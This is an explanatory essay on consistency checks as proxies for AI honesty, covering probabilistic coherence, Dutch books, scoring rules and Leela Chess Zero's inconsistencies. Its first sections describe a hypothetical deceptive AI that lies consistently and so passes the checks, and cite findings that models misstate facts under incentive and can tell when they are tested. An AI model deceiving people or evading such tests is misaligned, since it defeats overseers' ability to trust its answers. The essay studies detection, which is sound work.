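# Consistency Conditions as Checkable Proxies for AI Honesty

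## Honesty, truth and consistency, and why answers may be impossible to grade

A consistency check puts several related questions to an AI system and tests whether the answers could all be correct, which doesn't require an answer key. If a system answers yes to both "Will the bill pass this year?" and "Will the bill fail to pass this year?", one answer must be wrong, and anyone can see that without knowing about the bill. Researchers turned to these checks because AI systems have begun to answer questions that no person can grade, and because people who rely on the answers want to know whether the systems are honest. How much can anyone learn about a system's honesty from its answers alone?

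### Answers that nobody can mark

Chess engines already give answers that people cannot grade. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far above human level, gives each position a number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). People can check the engine's strength by counting its wins, but they cannot check whether the number it gives a position is right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that humans cannot establish the right verdict on a single move when the engine judges moves better than they do.

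Forecasting has recently reached roughly the same point. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, an elite group of human forecasters. The comparison is a little shaky because it extrapolates from human forecasts that the institute last collected in 2024. On the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the margin was 0.26 points a question, far too small to show that the professionals were ahead (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

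So someone who asks one of these systems about an event in 2028 may have nobody better to consult, and has to wait for the event to check the answer. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) addresses this situation with 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028. Other questions never resolve. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of whether voting for Democrats hurts the economy. People can observe the economy after an election, but not the one that the opposite result would have produced.

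### Four answerers

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, known independently of the system under test. A chess position has a correct evaluation and a question about 2028 will have a correct answer, but the tester has no ground truth for either. Truthfulness means saying what is true, while honesty, in the narrow sense common in AI research, means saying what one believes, whether or not the belief is true.

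Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, put these ideas into logic. A system is truthful if, for every statement S, its stating S implies that S is true. It is honest if its stating S implies that it believes S. They add a third property, being "undeluded", which holds if the system's believing S implies that S is true. An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful, since what it states it believes, and what it believes is so. Take away either half and the guarantee goes. (A system that believes nothing and says nothing has all three properties, which is why the authors want developers to aim for useful answers at the same time.)

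Unlike honesty and truth, consistency is a property of a group of answers rather than a single answer. A consistency condition is a relation that the correct answers to a group of related questions must satisfy, whatever those answers are. A group of answers that breaks the condition is called a violation.

An AI system's answers can be honest, true or consistent without being all three. For example, suppose an ageing dam will fail in 2028, but nobody knows this yet. An engineer asks four AI systems whether the dam will stand until the end of 2028 and then, separately, whether it will fail before then.

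| Answerer | What it has worked out | "Will it stand?" | "Will it fail?" | Truthful? | Honest? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | It will fail | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest and wrong | It will stand | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deceptive but consistent | It will fail | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Self-contradictory | Unclear | Yes | Yes | One answer of two | Unclear | No |

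The engineer sees only the two columns of answers, and the honest but mistaken system gives word-for-word the same answers as the deceptive one. Until the dam fails, she also cannot tell which of the three consistent systems is right. Her check identifies the self-contradictory system but does not distinguish among the other three.

More questions would help her only if the systems answered some of them differently. Santos-Grueiro (2026) states the general point formally in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If two hypotheses about a system's inner dispositions predict the same distribution of observable behaviour under a test, no rule based only on that behaviour can distinguish them. He is mainly concerned with models that can tell when they are being tested, but the deceptive answerer doesn't need that ability, because it only has to keep its answers consistent.

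The engineer also should not conclude that the self-contradictory system is lying. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) observe in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that testers typically query forecasting systems on each question independently. The first answer may therefore not affect the second, and a system with no settled view of the dam could easily say yes both times without intending to mislead.

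In practice, systems fairly often give answers that are consistent but wrong. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) measured consistency and accuracy answer by answer on four sets of financial questions, using two families of frontier models. Of the incorrect answers, 60% scored 0.8 or higher for consistency. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant of the question. These figures are not evidence of deception.

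The gap between honesty and accuracy also appears in real systems, at least where researchers hold the ground truth. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave each model a task with an incentive to misstate a fact, such as writing a press statement, then asked about the same fact in neutral terms to find out what the model believed. If the first statement contradicted that belief, they counted it as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Measuring only the accuracy of the neutral answers would not have revealed the decline in honesty.

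Some philosophers think that "saying what one believes" is too narrow a definition of honesty. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, borrow an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true and which she believes, but she also had a date with him the night before. On their account, an act is honest insofar as it gives the other person good reason to trust the speaker as a cooperative partner, and Mary's reply fails that test. The objection seems right about honesty between people. However, it mostly makes honesty harder to assess with consistency checks, since Mary's reply contradicts nothing else she believes and could be part of a perfectly consistent set of answers. The checks have the best chance of detecting dishonesty in the narrow sense,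 where a speaker says something she doesn't believe.

### What a check consists of

Researchers use three families of conditions. Logical conditions concern which claims can be true together, and the simplest pairs a claim with its negation, as with the dam. Probabilistic conditions concern numbers. For example, a team's chance of winning a tournament cannot exceed its chance of surviving the group stage, because it must survive the group stage to win. Paraphrase conditions require the same answer when a question is reworded, as with "Will it rain in Lisbon tomorrow?" and "Is Lisbon going to get rain tomorrow?"

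Fluri and colleagues give all of these a single form. Let x₁, x₂, … be questions and y₁, y₂, … their correct answers, which nobody needs to know. A condition consists of two relations, P among questions and Q among answers, chosen so that whenever P holds among the questions, Q must hold among the correct answers. Write f(x₁) for the system's answer to x₁, and so on. The system is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all questions,

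P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

Their example was the 2026 football World Cup, then three years off. Let x₁ be the question of how likely Argentina is to win it, and x₂ the question of how likely Argentina is to survive the group stage. P is the relation "the first event cannot happen without the second", and Q is the relation "the first number is no larger than the second". If a system answers 50% and 40%, P holds but Q fails. Two correct answers would satisfy Q, so at least one of these is wrong. The check does not reveal which, but it works without knowing the result of the tournament.

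A single group of answers like this is enough to show that a system is inconsistent. Showing that a system is consistent would require ruling out every possible violation, which Fluri and colleagues note is hard for most properties. They mostly chose conditions that hold without exception. Any violation of such a condition is a genuine error, but they probably miss errors that a looser condition would have caught.

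All of this depends on the tester getting P right. A third candidate could win an election, so the correct answer to both "Will the Democrats win?" and "Will the Republicans win?" could be no, even though the questions look like a claim and its negation. A system that answered no to both would not have contradicted itself, and the apparent violation would be the tester's mistake. The risk of such mistakes grows when testers have a language model write thousands of related questions. Paleka and colleagues did this, then had a model check each group of questions and reject it if, for instance, the conditions for settling the second question were not the negation of the conditions for settling the first.

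### An older idea from software testing

Programmers met the problem of answers that can't be graded decades ago. A software test usually needs an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is right, and many programs have no practical one. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to test without an oracle. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can confirm by looking that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can ask for the return journey and compare. And if the route passes through v, the distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to the original distance. In their worked example, a program with one faulty line returns a distance of 34 from c to a. Querying the return journey and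 the two legs through b exposes the fault.

Fluri and colleagues present their method as an instance of metamorphic testing. They say the novelty is in applying it where the correct answer is beyond human knowledge, not just expensive to get.

In the older paper, Chen and colleagues also assume that a faulty program asked for the return journey will most likely make a different error, and so give a different length. The check depends on this assumption, because a fault that gave the same wrong length in both directions would pass. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary bugs, since nothing coordinates one error with the next. It is much less reasonable for a system that picks each answer to agree with the others, as the deceptive answerer did to pass the engineer's checks.

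### A property that a machine can check

Much of the appeal of consistency conditions is that one can write them down. Some people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, want to state the properties they are after so exactly that a proof or a program could decide whether a system has them. Consistency conditions oblige. Writing p(A) for the probability that a system gives to a claim A, the three examples become:

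- p(A) + p(not A) = 1, for a claim and its negation;
- p(A) ≤ p(B), where A cannot happen without B;
- p(A) = p(B), where A and B are two wordings of one claim.

A few lines of code can test each of these conditions without relying on human opinion about A or B. Paleka and colleagues tested most of their forecasters on 5,000 groups of questions each.

The definition of honesty in *Truthful AI* is equally exact on paper, at one line of logic, but it is hard to apply because it depends on what the AI system "believes". Evans and colleagues take no strong position on how to ascribe beliefs to a system, but they expect a good method to predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently, and to correspond to the computations that cause that behaviour. They also warn that a developer who wanted a system free to lie could make it so opaque that nobody could tell what it believed. Researchers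 can sometimes work out what a model assesses as true by looking inside it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where they cannot.

One way around this is to use consistency as a proxy for belief, as Ren and colleagues did in the benchmark described above. They asked each model the neutral question three times, added two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims, and recorded "no belief" if the answers disagreed. This catches a model that lies only under pressure, but a model that told the same lie in the neutral setting would be classified as honest and misinformed.

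Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to define honesty without relying on belief in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor honest if it approximates a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from some starting probabilities and a fixed body of data, and if it is non-strategic, meaning that the effects of giving an answer don't influence the answer. Such a predictor can still be mistaken, for example when the data are thin. Consistency checks can test part of this definition, because an exact posterior satisfies every condition in the list above and a predictor that violates them badly cannot be close to one. The checks can't establish that a predictor is non-strategic, because that depends on how it came to give its answers, and two predictors could give the same answers for different reasons.

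A machine can check whether a system's answers are consistent, but consistency is not the same as the honesty that people care about. Fluri and colleagues suggest that their tests could one day help to detect lies, but they note that this assumes a system can give consistent answers more easily when it is telling the truth. If they are right, enough questions should expose inconsistencies in a lying system's answers. More questions won't help, though, if a capable system can lie consistently just as easily as it can tell the truth.

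## What logical, probabilistic and paraphrase conditions rule out

People disagree about how much consistency reveals about honesty, but they agree on the mathematics, which starts with counting. In the earlier example of the engineer and her dam, let P be the claim that the dam will fail before the end of 2028, and Q the claim that an earthquake will strike the valley before then. The engineer asks an AI system five yes-or-no questions: P, Q, not-P, P-and-Q (both will happen) and P-or-Q (at least one will happen).

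Five yes-or-no questions can be answered in 2⁵ = 32 ways, but only four are consistent, because the answers to P and Q logically determine the other three.

| What happens | P | Q | not-P | P-and-Q | P-or-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam fails, earthquake | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dam fails, no earthquake | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Dam stands, earthquake | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
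| Dam stands, no earthquake | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Each row is a possible world, meaning a logically consistent assignment of true or false to every claim under discussion. One row is true, and the other three are consistent but false. A false row can be far from the truth. If the dam fails and there is an earthquake, a system that gave the answers in the bottom row got all five questions wrong without violating any condition.

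The engineer can't get rid of the false rows by asking more questions built from P and Q. In general, n independent basic claims have 2ⁿ possible worlds, and each world fixes the answer to every question built from those claims with "and", "or" and "not". Adding m such compound questions multiplies the number of answer patterns by 2ᵐ, but 2ⁿ of them are still consistent. With ten basic claims and a hundred compound questions, there are about 10³³ patterns, of which 1,024 are consistent and 1,023 of those are false.

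This test detects random answers but not false answers that are consistent with each other. A system that tossed a coin for each answer would pass with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, while a system that chose one false description of the world and answered every question from it would always pass.

The count depends on the basic claims being independent. If the engineer knew that this dam could not survive an earthquake, she could strike out the third row. But she would be relying on a fact about the dam, not on logic alone.

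### What a violation proves

A violation proves at least one error but doesn't show which answer is wrong, as with Argentina's chances in the World Cup. Two violations don't necessarily prove two errors. Suppose the system says yes to P, Q, not-P and P-or-Q, and no to P-and-Q. It has affirmed both P and not-P, and it has affirmed P and Q separately while denying them together. Changing the answer on P to no repairs both violations and gives the third row of the table, so one mistake could have caused both.

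If a system commits k violations and no two of them share a question, it has made at least k errors, because each violation includes at least one wrong answer. A sharper lower bound is the smallest number of answers that would have to change to make the full set consistent. The true answers are consistent, so the system has made at least that many errors. It may have made far more. The system that gave the answers in the bottom row, for example, got five wrong even though its answers were already consistent.

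### Betting against a forecast

Forecasting systems usually give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. These probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution over possible worlds could yield them all. In the dam example, the four rows of the table could have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. The probability of P is the total weight of the rows where P is true, which is 0.3. The same method gives 0.2 for Q, 0.7 for not-P, 0.1 for P-and-Q and 0.4 for P-or-Q. Any other weights that add up to 1 would also give coherent answers, even if the weights were unreasonable.

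Deciding whether a set of probabilities is consistent is an old problem. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) traces it to George Boole, who in 1854 wanted to calculate the probability of one event from the probabilities of others connected with it. The best-known answer, from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, involves gambling.

A stated probability p(A) can be treated as the price at which a bettor may buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of bets, made at someone's stated probabilities, on which that person loses money in every possible world. Stated probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them, a theorem that goes back to de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937).

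Half of this is easy to see. If the probabilities come from one distribution over worlds, every ticket is worth its price on average under that distribution. Any combination of bets therefore has an average gain of zero, so it can't win in every world.

Geometry shows why a bettor can make a sure profit against any incoherent forecast. Plot each forecast as a point with one coordinate per claim, and each possible world as a point with a 1 for every true claim and a 0 for every false one. De Finetti showed that the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these world-points. They form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners are the worlds. For P, Q and P-and-Q, the corners are (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0), and the solid is a tetrahedron that fills one sixth of the cube of all possible forecasts. If a forecast lies outside the solid, a plane can separate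 it from all the corners. The direction perpendicular to that plane gives the bettor's stakes, meaning how much of each ticket to buy or sell, and these stakes win in every world.

### How incoherent is a forecast?

A real forecaster will almost never be exactly coherent. The probabilities it gives P and not-P must add up to exactly 1, so a system that gave 0.50 and 0.51 would be incoherent. Testers therefore want to know how large a violation is.

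Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure it by arbitrage profit, the largest gain that a bettor can guarantee against the stated probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probability that the system gives to event i, let bᵢ be the bettor's stake on that event (negative for a sale), and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in world j and 0 if it doesn't. The arbitrage profit is

max over stakes b, with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the minimum over worlds j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

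The bettor chooses the stakes that give the highest profit in the worst case. The cap on total stakes keeps this profit finite, since without it the bettor could keep doubling every bet. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves routinely.

Andrews and Sarkar asked language models how likely it was that a stock's return on a future day would fall within various ranges, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. In one particularly incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to the range from −1 to 1. The wide range combines the two narrow ones, so its probability should have been their sum, 0.7833.

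A bettor can exploit the difference by buying a third of a ticket on each narrow range and selling a third of a ticket on the wide one. The purchases cost 0.2611 and the sale brings in 0.2722. If the return lands in the wide range, the bettor collects a third on one of the narrow tickets and pays out a third on the wide ticket. If it lands anywhere else, no ticket pays, so the bettor keeps 0.0111 either way.

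That number has a second meaning. Raise both narrow probabilities by 0.0111, lower the wide one by 0.0111, and the forecast becomes coherent. No repair can get away with changing every answer by less. Arbitrage profit always equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast in this sense, where distance means the largest change to any one answer. Andrews and Sarkar derive the equality from the minimax theorem, which implies that the bettor could guarantee no more by learning the distribution over worlds before choosing the stakes. Against a known distribution, the best plan is to put the whole stake on whichever answer is furthest off. (The equality also shows how little rounding matters. Answers rounded to four decimal places can create an arbitrage profit of at most 0.00005.)

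The linear program is also exhaustive. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that if a set of answers passes, no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent. The result still depends on which questions the tester asked, and adding questions can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it. Passing also implies nothing about accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is coherent but certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%.

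### Ten smaller checks

Many tests use small groups of questions with a known relation between them. Paleka and colleagues used the ten relations in this table. The last column adds an example of answers that violate each one.

| Check | Questions | Condition | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P; not-P | p(P) + p(not-P) = 1 | 0.5; 0.6 |
| Paraphrase | P; P′, a rewording of P | p(P) = p(P′) | 0.7; 0.4 |
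| Consequence | P; Q, where P cannot happen without Q | p(P) ≤ p(Q) | 0.5; 0.4 |
| And | P; Q; P-and-Q | max(p(P) + p(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ p(P-and-Q) ≤ min(p(P), p(Q)) | 0.7; 0.6; 0.2 |
| Or | P; Q; P-or-Q | max(p(P), p(Q)) ≤ p(P-or-Q) ≤ min(1, p(P) + p(Q)) | 0.3; 0.2; 0.6 |
| And-or | P; Q; P-and-Q; P-or-Q | p(P) + p(Q) = p(P-and-Q) + p(P-or-Q) | 0.5; 0.4; 0.2; 0.8 |
| But | P; Q-but-not-P; P-or-Q | p(P-or-Q) = p(P) + p(Q-but-not-P) | 0.4000; 0.3833; 0.8167 |
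| Conditional | P; Q given P; P-and-Q | p(P) × p(Q given P) = p(P-and-Q) | 0.5; 0.4; 0.3 |
| Double conditional | P; Q given P; R given P-and-Q; all three | p(P) × p(Q given P) × p(R given P-and-Q) = p(all three) | 0.5; 0.5; 0.5; 0.3 |
| Expected evidence | P; Q; P given Q; P given not-Q | p(P) = p(P given Q) × p(Q) + p(P given not-Q) × (1 − p(Q)) | 0.5; 0.5; 0.4; 0.3 |

The contradiction in the expected-evidence example may be less obvious than in the others. Someone might put the dam's chance of failing at 50%, but lower it to 40% on learning that an earthquake was coming and to 30% on learning that none was. They would lower their estimate either way, so 50% is too high given their other two estimates.

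The and-or example shows why one check can't replace another. The 0.2 for P-and-Q passes the "and" check and the 0.8 for P-or-Q passes the "or" check, but the four probabilities can't all be right.

Paleka and colleagues also measure violations by guaranteed profit, but in a different market. Their imaginary market maker changes prices as the bettor trades, and the bettor earns log r − log p for moving the price of a true claim from p to r. Suppose a system gives a to P and b to not-P. The bettor moves the two prices to r and 1 − r, choosing r so that the profit is the same whether or not P is true. The guaranteed profit comes out as

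−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This is zero exactly when a + b = 1. For a = 0.5 and b = 0.6 it is about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues chose for failing a group of answers. For a = 0.50 and b = 0.51 it is about 0.0001, so that pair passes.

The logarithmic formula gives more weight to inconsistencies near certainty than the linear program does. The answers 0.5 and 0.6 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as do 0.89 and 0.01, and the linear program assigns both pairs a profit of 0.05. The logarithmic formula gives about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01, nearly six times its figure for 0.5 and 0.6, because a small change in a probability close to 0 or 1 is a large change in the odds. Both measures classify the same negation pairs as coherent, but they can rank two systems differently.

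Each of the ten checks involves at most four questions, and a set of forecasts can pass small checks while being inconsistent as a whole. Finger gives the example of a doctor who thinks that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes. Each gene appears in 60% of the patients. The corresponding forecasts are a probability of 0.6 for each gene and, for each pair of genes, a probability of 1 that a patient has at least one of the two. The forecasts for any one pair are consistent, since two genes at 60% each can cover every patient. But if every patient has at least two genes, the three genes' probabilities must add up to at least 2, and they add up to only 1.8.

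A bettor who buys one ticket on each gene and sells one ticket on each pair makes at least 0.2 on every patient. This guaranteed profit requires all six answers, because any five of them are coherent.

### Why incoherence costs accuracy

A companion theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) concerns accuracy instead of guaranteed betting losses, which may seem a more natural standard for a system that never bets.

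The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over questions. Lower is better. Suppose a system gives 0.6 to P and 0.6 to not-P. Whichever claim is true, the squared error is 0.16 on the true claim and 0.36 on the false one, for a total of 0.52. Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 would have given errors of 0.25 each, for a total of 0.50. The system could have reduced its total error by 0.02 without learning anything about P.

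Predd and colleagues prove that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty in every possible world, and that no forecast beats a coherent one in this way.

For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Let f be an incoherent forecast, let g be the nearest point to f in the polytope of coherent forecasts, and let w be any possible world. The total squared error of f in that world is the squared distance |f − w|², which expands to

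|f − w|² = |f − g|² + |g − w|² + 2(f − g)·(g − w).

The last term can't be negative. If it were, moving a short way from g towards w would bring us closer to f. The straight line from g to w lies inside the polytope, so g would not be the nearest point to f. Dropping the last term leaves |f − w|² ≥ |f − g|² + |g − w|². The repaired forecast g therefore beats f by at least |f − g|² in every world. For 0.6 and 0.6, the nearest coherent forecast is 0.5 and 0.5, and |f − g|² = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which equals the saving above.

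The guarantee covers only the total error for a group of answers, so a single answer can get worse. If P is true, moving the forecasts for P and not-P from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the squared error on P from 0.16 to 0.25, but lowers the error on not-P by more, from 0.36 to 0.25. The guarantee also compares a forecast only with its own repair, so it doesn't rule out a coherent forecaster who is certain of a falsehood. Giving 0 to P and 1 to not-P when P is true produces a total error of 2.00, almost four times that of the incoherent 0.6 and 0.6.

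Predd and colleagues prove the same result for every continuous proper scoring rule, not just squared error. A rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by stating the probability they actually hold. Under squared error, someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying so and 0.2425 for saying 0.65. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, saying 0.65 would cut the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so the forecaster would have an incentive to lie. Predd and colleagues mostly assumed that the total penalty is a sum over questions, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to much weaker assumptions.

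Dragonevskiy (2026) observes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that the geometric proof works for any closed convex set that contains all the possible worlds. So even if someone enforces only a few linear conditions, moving a forecast that violates them to the nearest point that satisfies them still improves its Brier score in every world.

### Same claim, same price

The paraphrase condition looks like the simplest. If a system gives 0.7 to one wording of a claim and 0.4 to another, a bettor can buy a ticket at 0.4, sell one at 0.7, and keep 0.3 whether or not the claim is true. Dragonevskiy calls the condition the "law of one price", after the economists' rule that identical goods should cost the same everywhere. A probability of b for not-P implies a probability of 1 − b for P, so Paleka and colleagues' formula for paraphrases is their negation formula with 1 − b in place of b.

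The paraphrase condition differs from the others because somebody has to certify that the two wordings mean the same. Anyone can see that P-and-Q can't happen without P, whatever P and Q are about. But in propositional logic, the two questions about rain in Lisbon are just different sentences, and no rule ties their probabilities together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several versions of the probability axioms. Some require certainty only about the truths of propositional logic, while others require it about all logical truths or all necessary truths. Deriving the paraphrase condition requires one of the broader versions, and a person or a model must then decide which pairs of sentences qualify.

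A tester's mistake can turn correct answers into violations. Paleka and colleagues print an example question whose title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but whose detailed criteria count any landing up to the end of December 2030. If SpaceX landed people there in June 2030, the correct answer would be no to the title and yes to the criteria. A tester who treated the two as wordings of one claim would wrongly mark those answers as inconsistent.

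Another, more principled objection is that wording can carry evidence. Dragonevskiy imagines a language model trained on text from two equal groups of writers, one asserting P and the other denying it. In this example, 80% of those who assert P write formally and 80% of those who deny it write informally. A model that has learned this text perfectly will give P a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. Both probabilities are correct for the text, because style is evidence of who is writing. Yet a bettor can buy a bet on P from the model at 0.2 and sell it back at 0.8, making a profit of 0.6 whether or not P is true.

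Dragonevskiy replies that a user chooses how to phrase a question, and that the choice reveals nothing about P. On this view, the condition applies only if whoever deploys the system has declared the wordings equivalent. The reply seems right about formality but less convincing about some of the notes that Andrews and Sarkar added to their forecasting questions to test whether irrelevant details changed the answers. "I had coffee this morning" plainly shouldn't affect a stock forecast, but "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" might reasonably do so, and Andrews and Sarkar concede that the optimism could be based on something.

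Andrews suggests writing the formal problem first and then describing it in words in several ways, so that the descriptions are equivalent by design. This removes much of the guesswork about whether they are equivalent, provided that nobody makes a mistake in writing them.

### The cost of checking everything

Because the linear program catches every incoherence, there is little reason to use smaller checks for a handful of questions. Smaller checks are useful when there are many questions, because the linear program then takes too long to solve.

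Checks on groups of a fixed size stay manageable as the number of questions grows. A thousand questions contain about 166 million groups of three, but each group is a tiny problem, and the number of groups grows only as the cube of the number of questions. By contrast, the full linear program needs a column for every possible world. Ten independent claims produce 1,024 worlds, and fifty produce more than 10¹⁵. Andrews correctly describes the program's running time as polynomial, but it is polynomial in the number of events and worlds. Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of worlds small by sorting each day's return into four ranges, so even their four-day questions involved only 256 worlds.

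Finger describes a method that avoids listing all the worlds by generating columns only as it needs them. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that deciding whether stated probabilities are coherent is NP-complete. This means that no method, including Finger's, can be fast in every case unless there are also fast methods for all the other problems whose solutions are quick to verify, many of which are considered hard. A coherent set of m probabilities does have a short proof, a list of at most m + 1 worlds with their weights, but that list can be hard to find.

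Their argument turns map colouring into forecasting. Suppose a publisher will print a map in red, green and blue. A forecaster gives each country a one-in-three chance of each colour, and is certain that no country will get two colours and no two neighbours will share one. If some colouring obeys these rules, the forecast is coherent, because cycling the colours gives two more valid colourings, and assigning each of the three a probability of one third reproduces the forecast. If no colouring obeys them, no possible world fits the forecast, so it is incoherent. A fast test for coherence would therefore also quickly settle whether three colours are enough, which is a famously hard problem for large maps. It is hard even though each of the forecaster's statements involves only one or two basic claims.

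Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg, for example, all border one another, so three colours aren't enough to give each country a different colour from its neighbours, and the forecast is incoherent. But the forecast is coherent for any three of the countries, so a tester who checked them three at a time would find nothing wrong.

Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that a computer can quickly check a whole set of statements if no statement involves more than two claims and the connections between claims never form a loop. There is probably no short checklist that works for every case. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) proves that even for forecasts about every pair of claims, no list of linear conditions of polynomial size can guarantee coherence, unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions. A tester with hundreds of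 interlocking questions will usually have to choose which groups to check, and will miss any contradiction that appears only in a larger group.

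## The case for consistency checks as error detectors

A failed consistency check proves an error, even if the tester is no good at the task herself. She will miss some violations if she can't check everything, but she can trust the ones she finds.

A contradiction means that a system has made a mistake, however capable the system is. Other ways of finding mistakes get worse as systems improve. When a grandmaster disagrees with a chess engine, for example, the grandmaster is usually wrong.

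People who take this view borrow two terms from software testing: a sound test flags only real errors, and a complete test flags every error. They choose soundness and accept that their checks will miss some errors. In a risk statement attached to their study, Fluri and colleagues wrote that an AI system that fails such checks has something wrong with it, but that nobody should treat a pass as a guarantee of safety.

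### Mistakes in a superhuman chess engine

Their 2023 study is the founding one for systems that outperform people. Its main subject was Leela Chess Zero, the engine that rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They tested it against four rules that a beginner can verify:

- **Board transformations.** If there are no pawns on the board and nobody can castle, direction doesn't matter, so rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the evaluation.
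- **Position mirroring.** If White and Black swap positions, and the turn passes with them, the player to move should have the same prospects as before.
- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning.
- **Recommended moves.** An evaluation assumes best play, so making the move that the engine considers best should leave the evaluation about where it was.

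For the first rule, Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 random positions without pawns, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference in evaluation. For the other rules, they used 400,000 positions from master games. Leela searched 400 nodes (positions it considers while looking ahead) before each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. The table gives the share of positions where two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than each amount.

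| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Leela is consistent most of the time. A difference of 0.05 between evaluations is small, but 0.5 is half the gap between a draw and a certain win. A difference that large occurred in 0.09% of the rotated and reflected positions, or about 180 of the 200,000. All versions of a position have the same true value, so if two evaluations differ by 0.5, at least one is wrong by at least 0.25.

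The first row isn't quite comparable with the others. It records the largest gap among several versions of each position, while the other rows compare a single pair. It also uses random positions without pawns, which look little like the ones in master games.

Some of the rare failures were severe. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Black had made the move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. Someone with no skill at chess could spot this inconsistency by comparing the two estimates.

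More search reduced Leela's consistency failures, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues increased the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, the share of recommended moves with a difference above 0.05 fell threefold, from 19.5% to 6.5%. The rate of larger failures fell somewhat faster. The trend was almost a straight line on logarithmic scales, so if it continued, cutting the small failures tenfold would take nearly 80 times as much search.

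All these figures come from positions that the researchers didn't choose for their difficulty. They also searched for large inconsistencies with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection and random change. It started with 1,000 random positions, favoured those that Leela evaluated most differently after a half-turn of the board, swapped pieces between them, altered them slightly and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. Against a version of Leela that searched 1,600 nodes, this found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, nine times the rate from random sampling. It found fewer small differences than random sampling did, because it selected for large ones. A low failure rate on ordinary positions is therefore weak evidence about how an engine will perform against someone trying to make it fail.

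### Bail and human rights

Legal decisions are also hard to grade, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released, and reasonable people disagree about which verdict is right.

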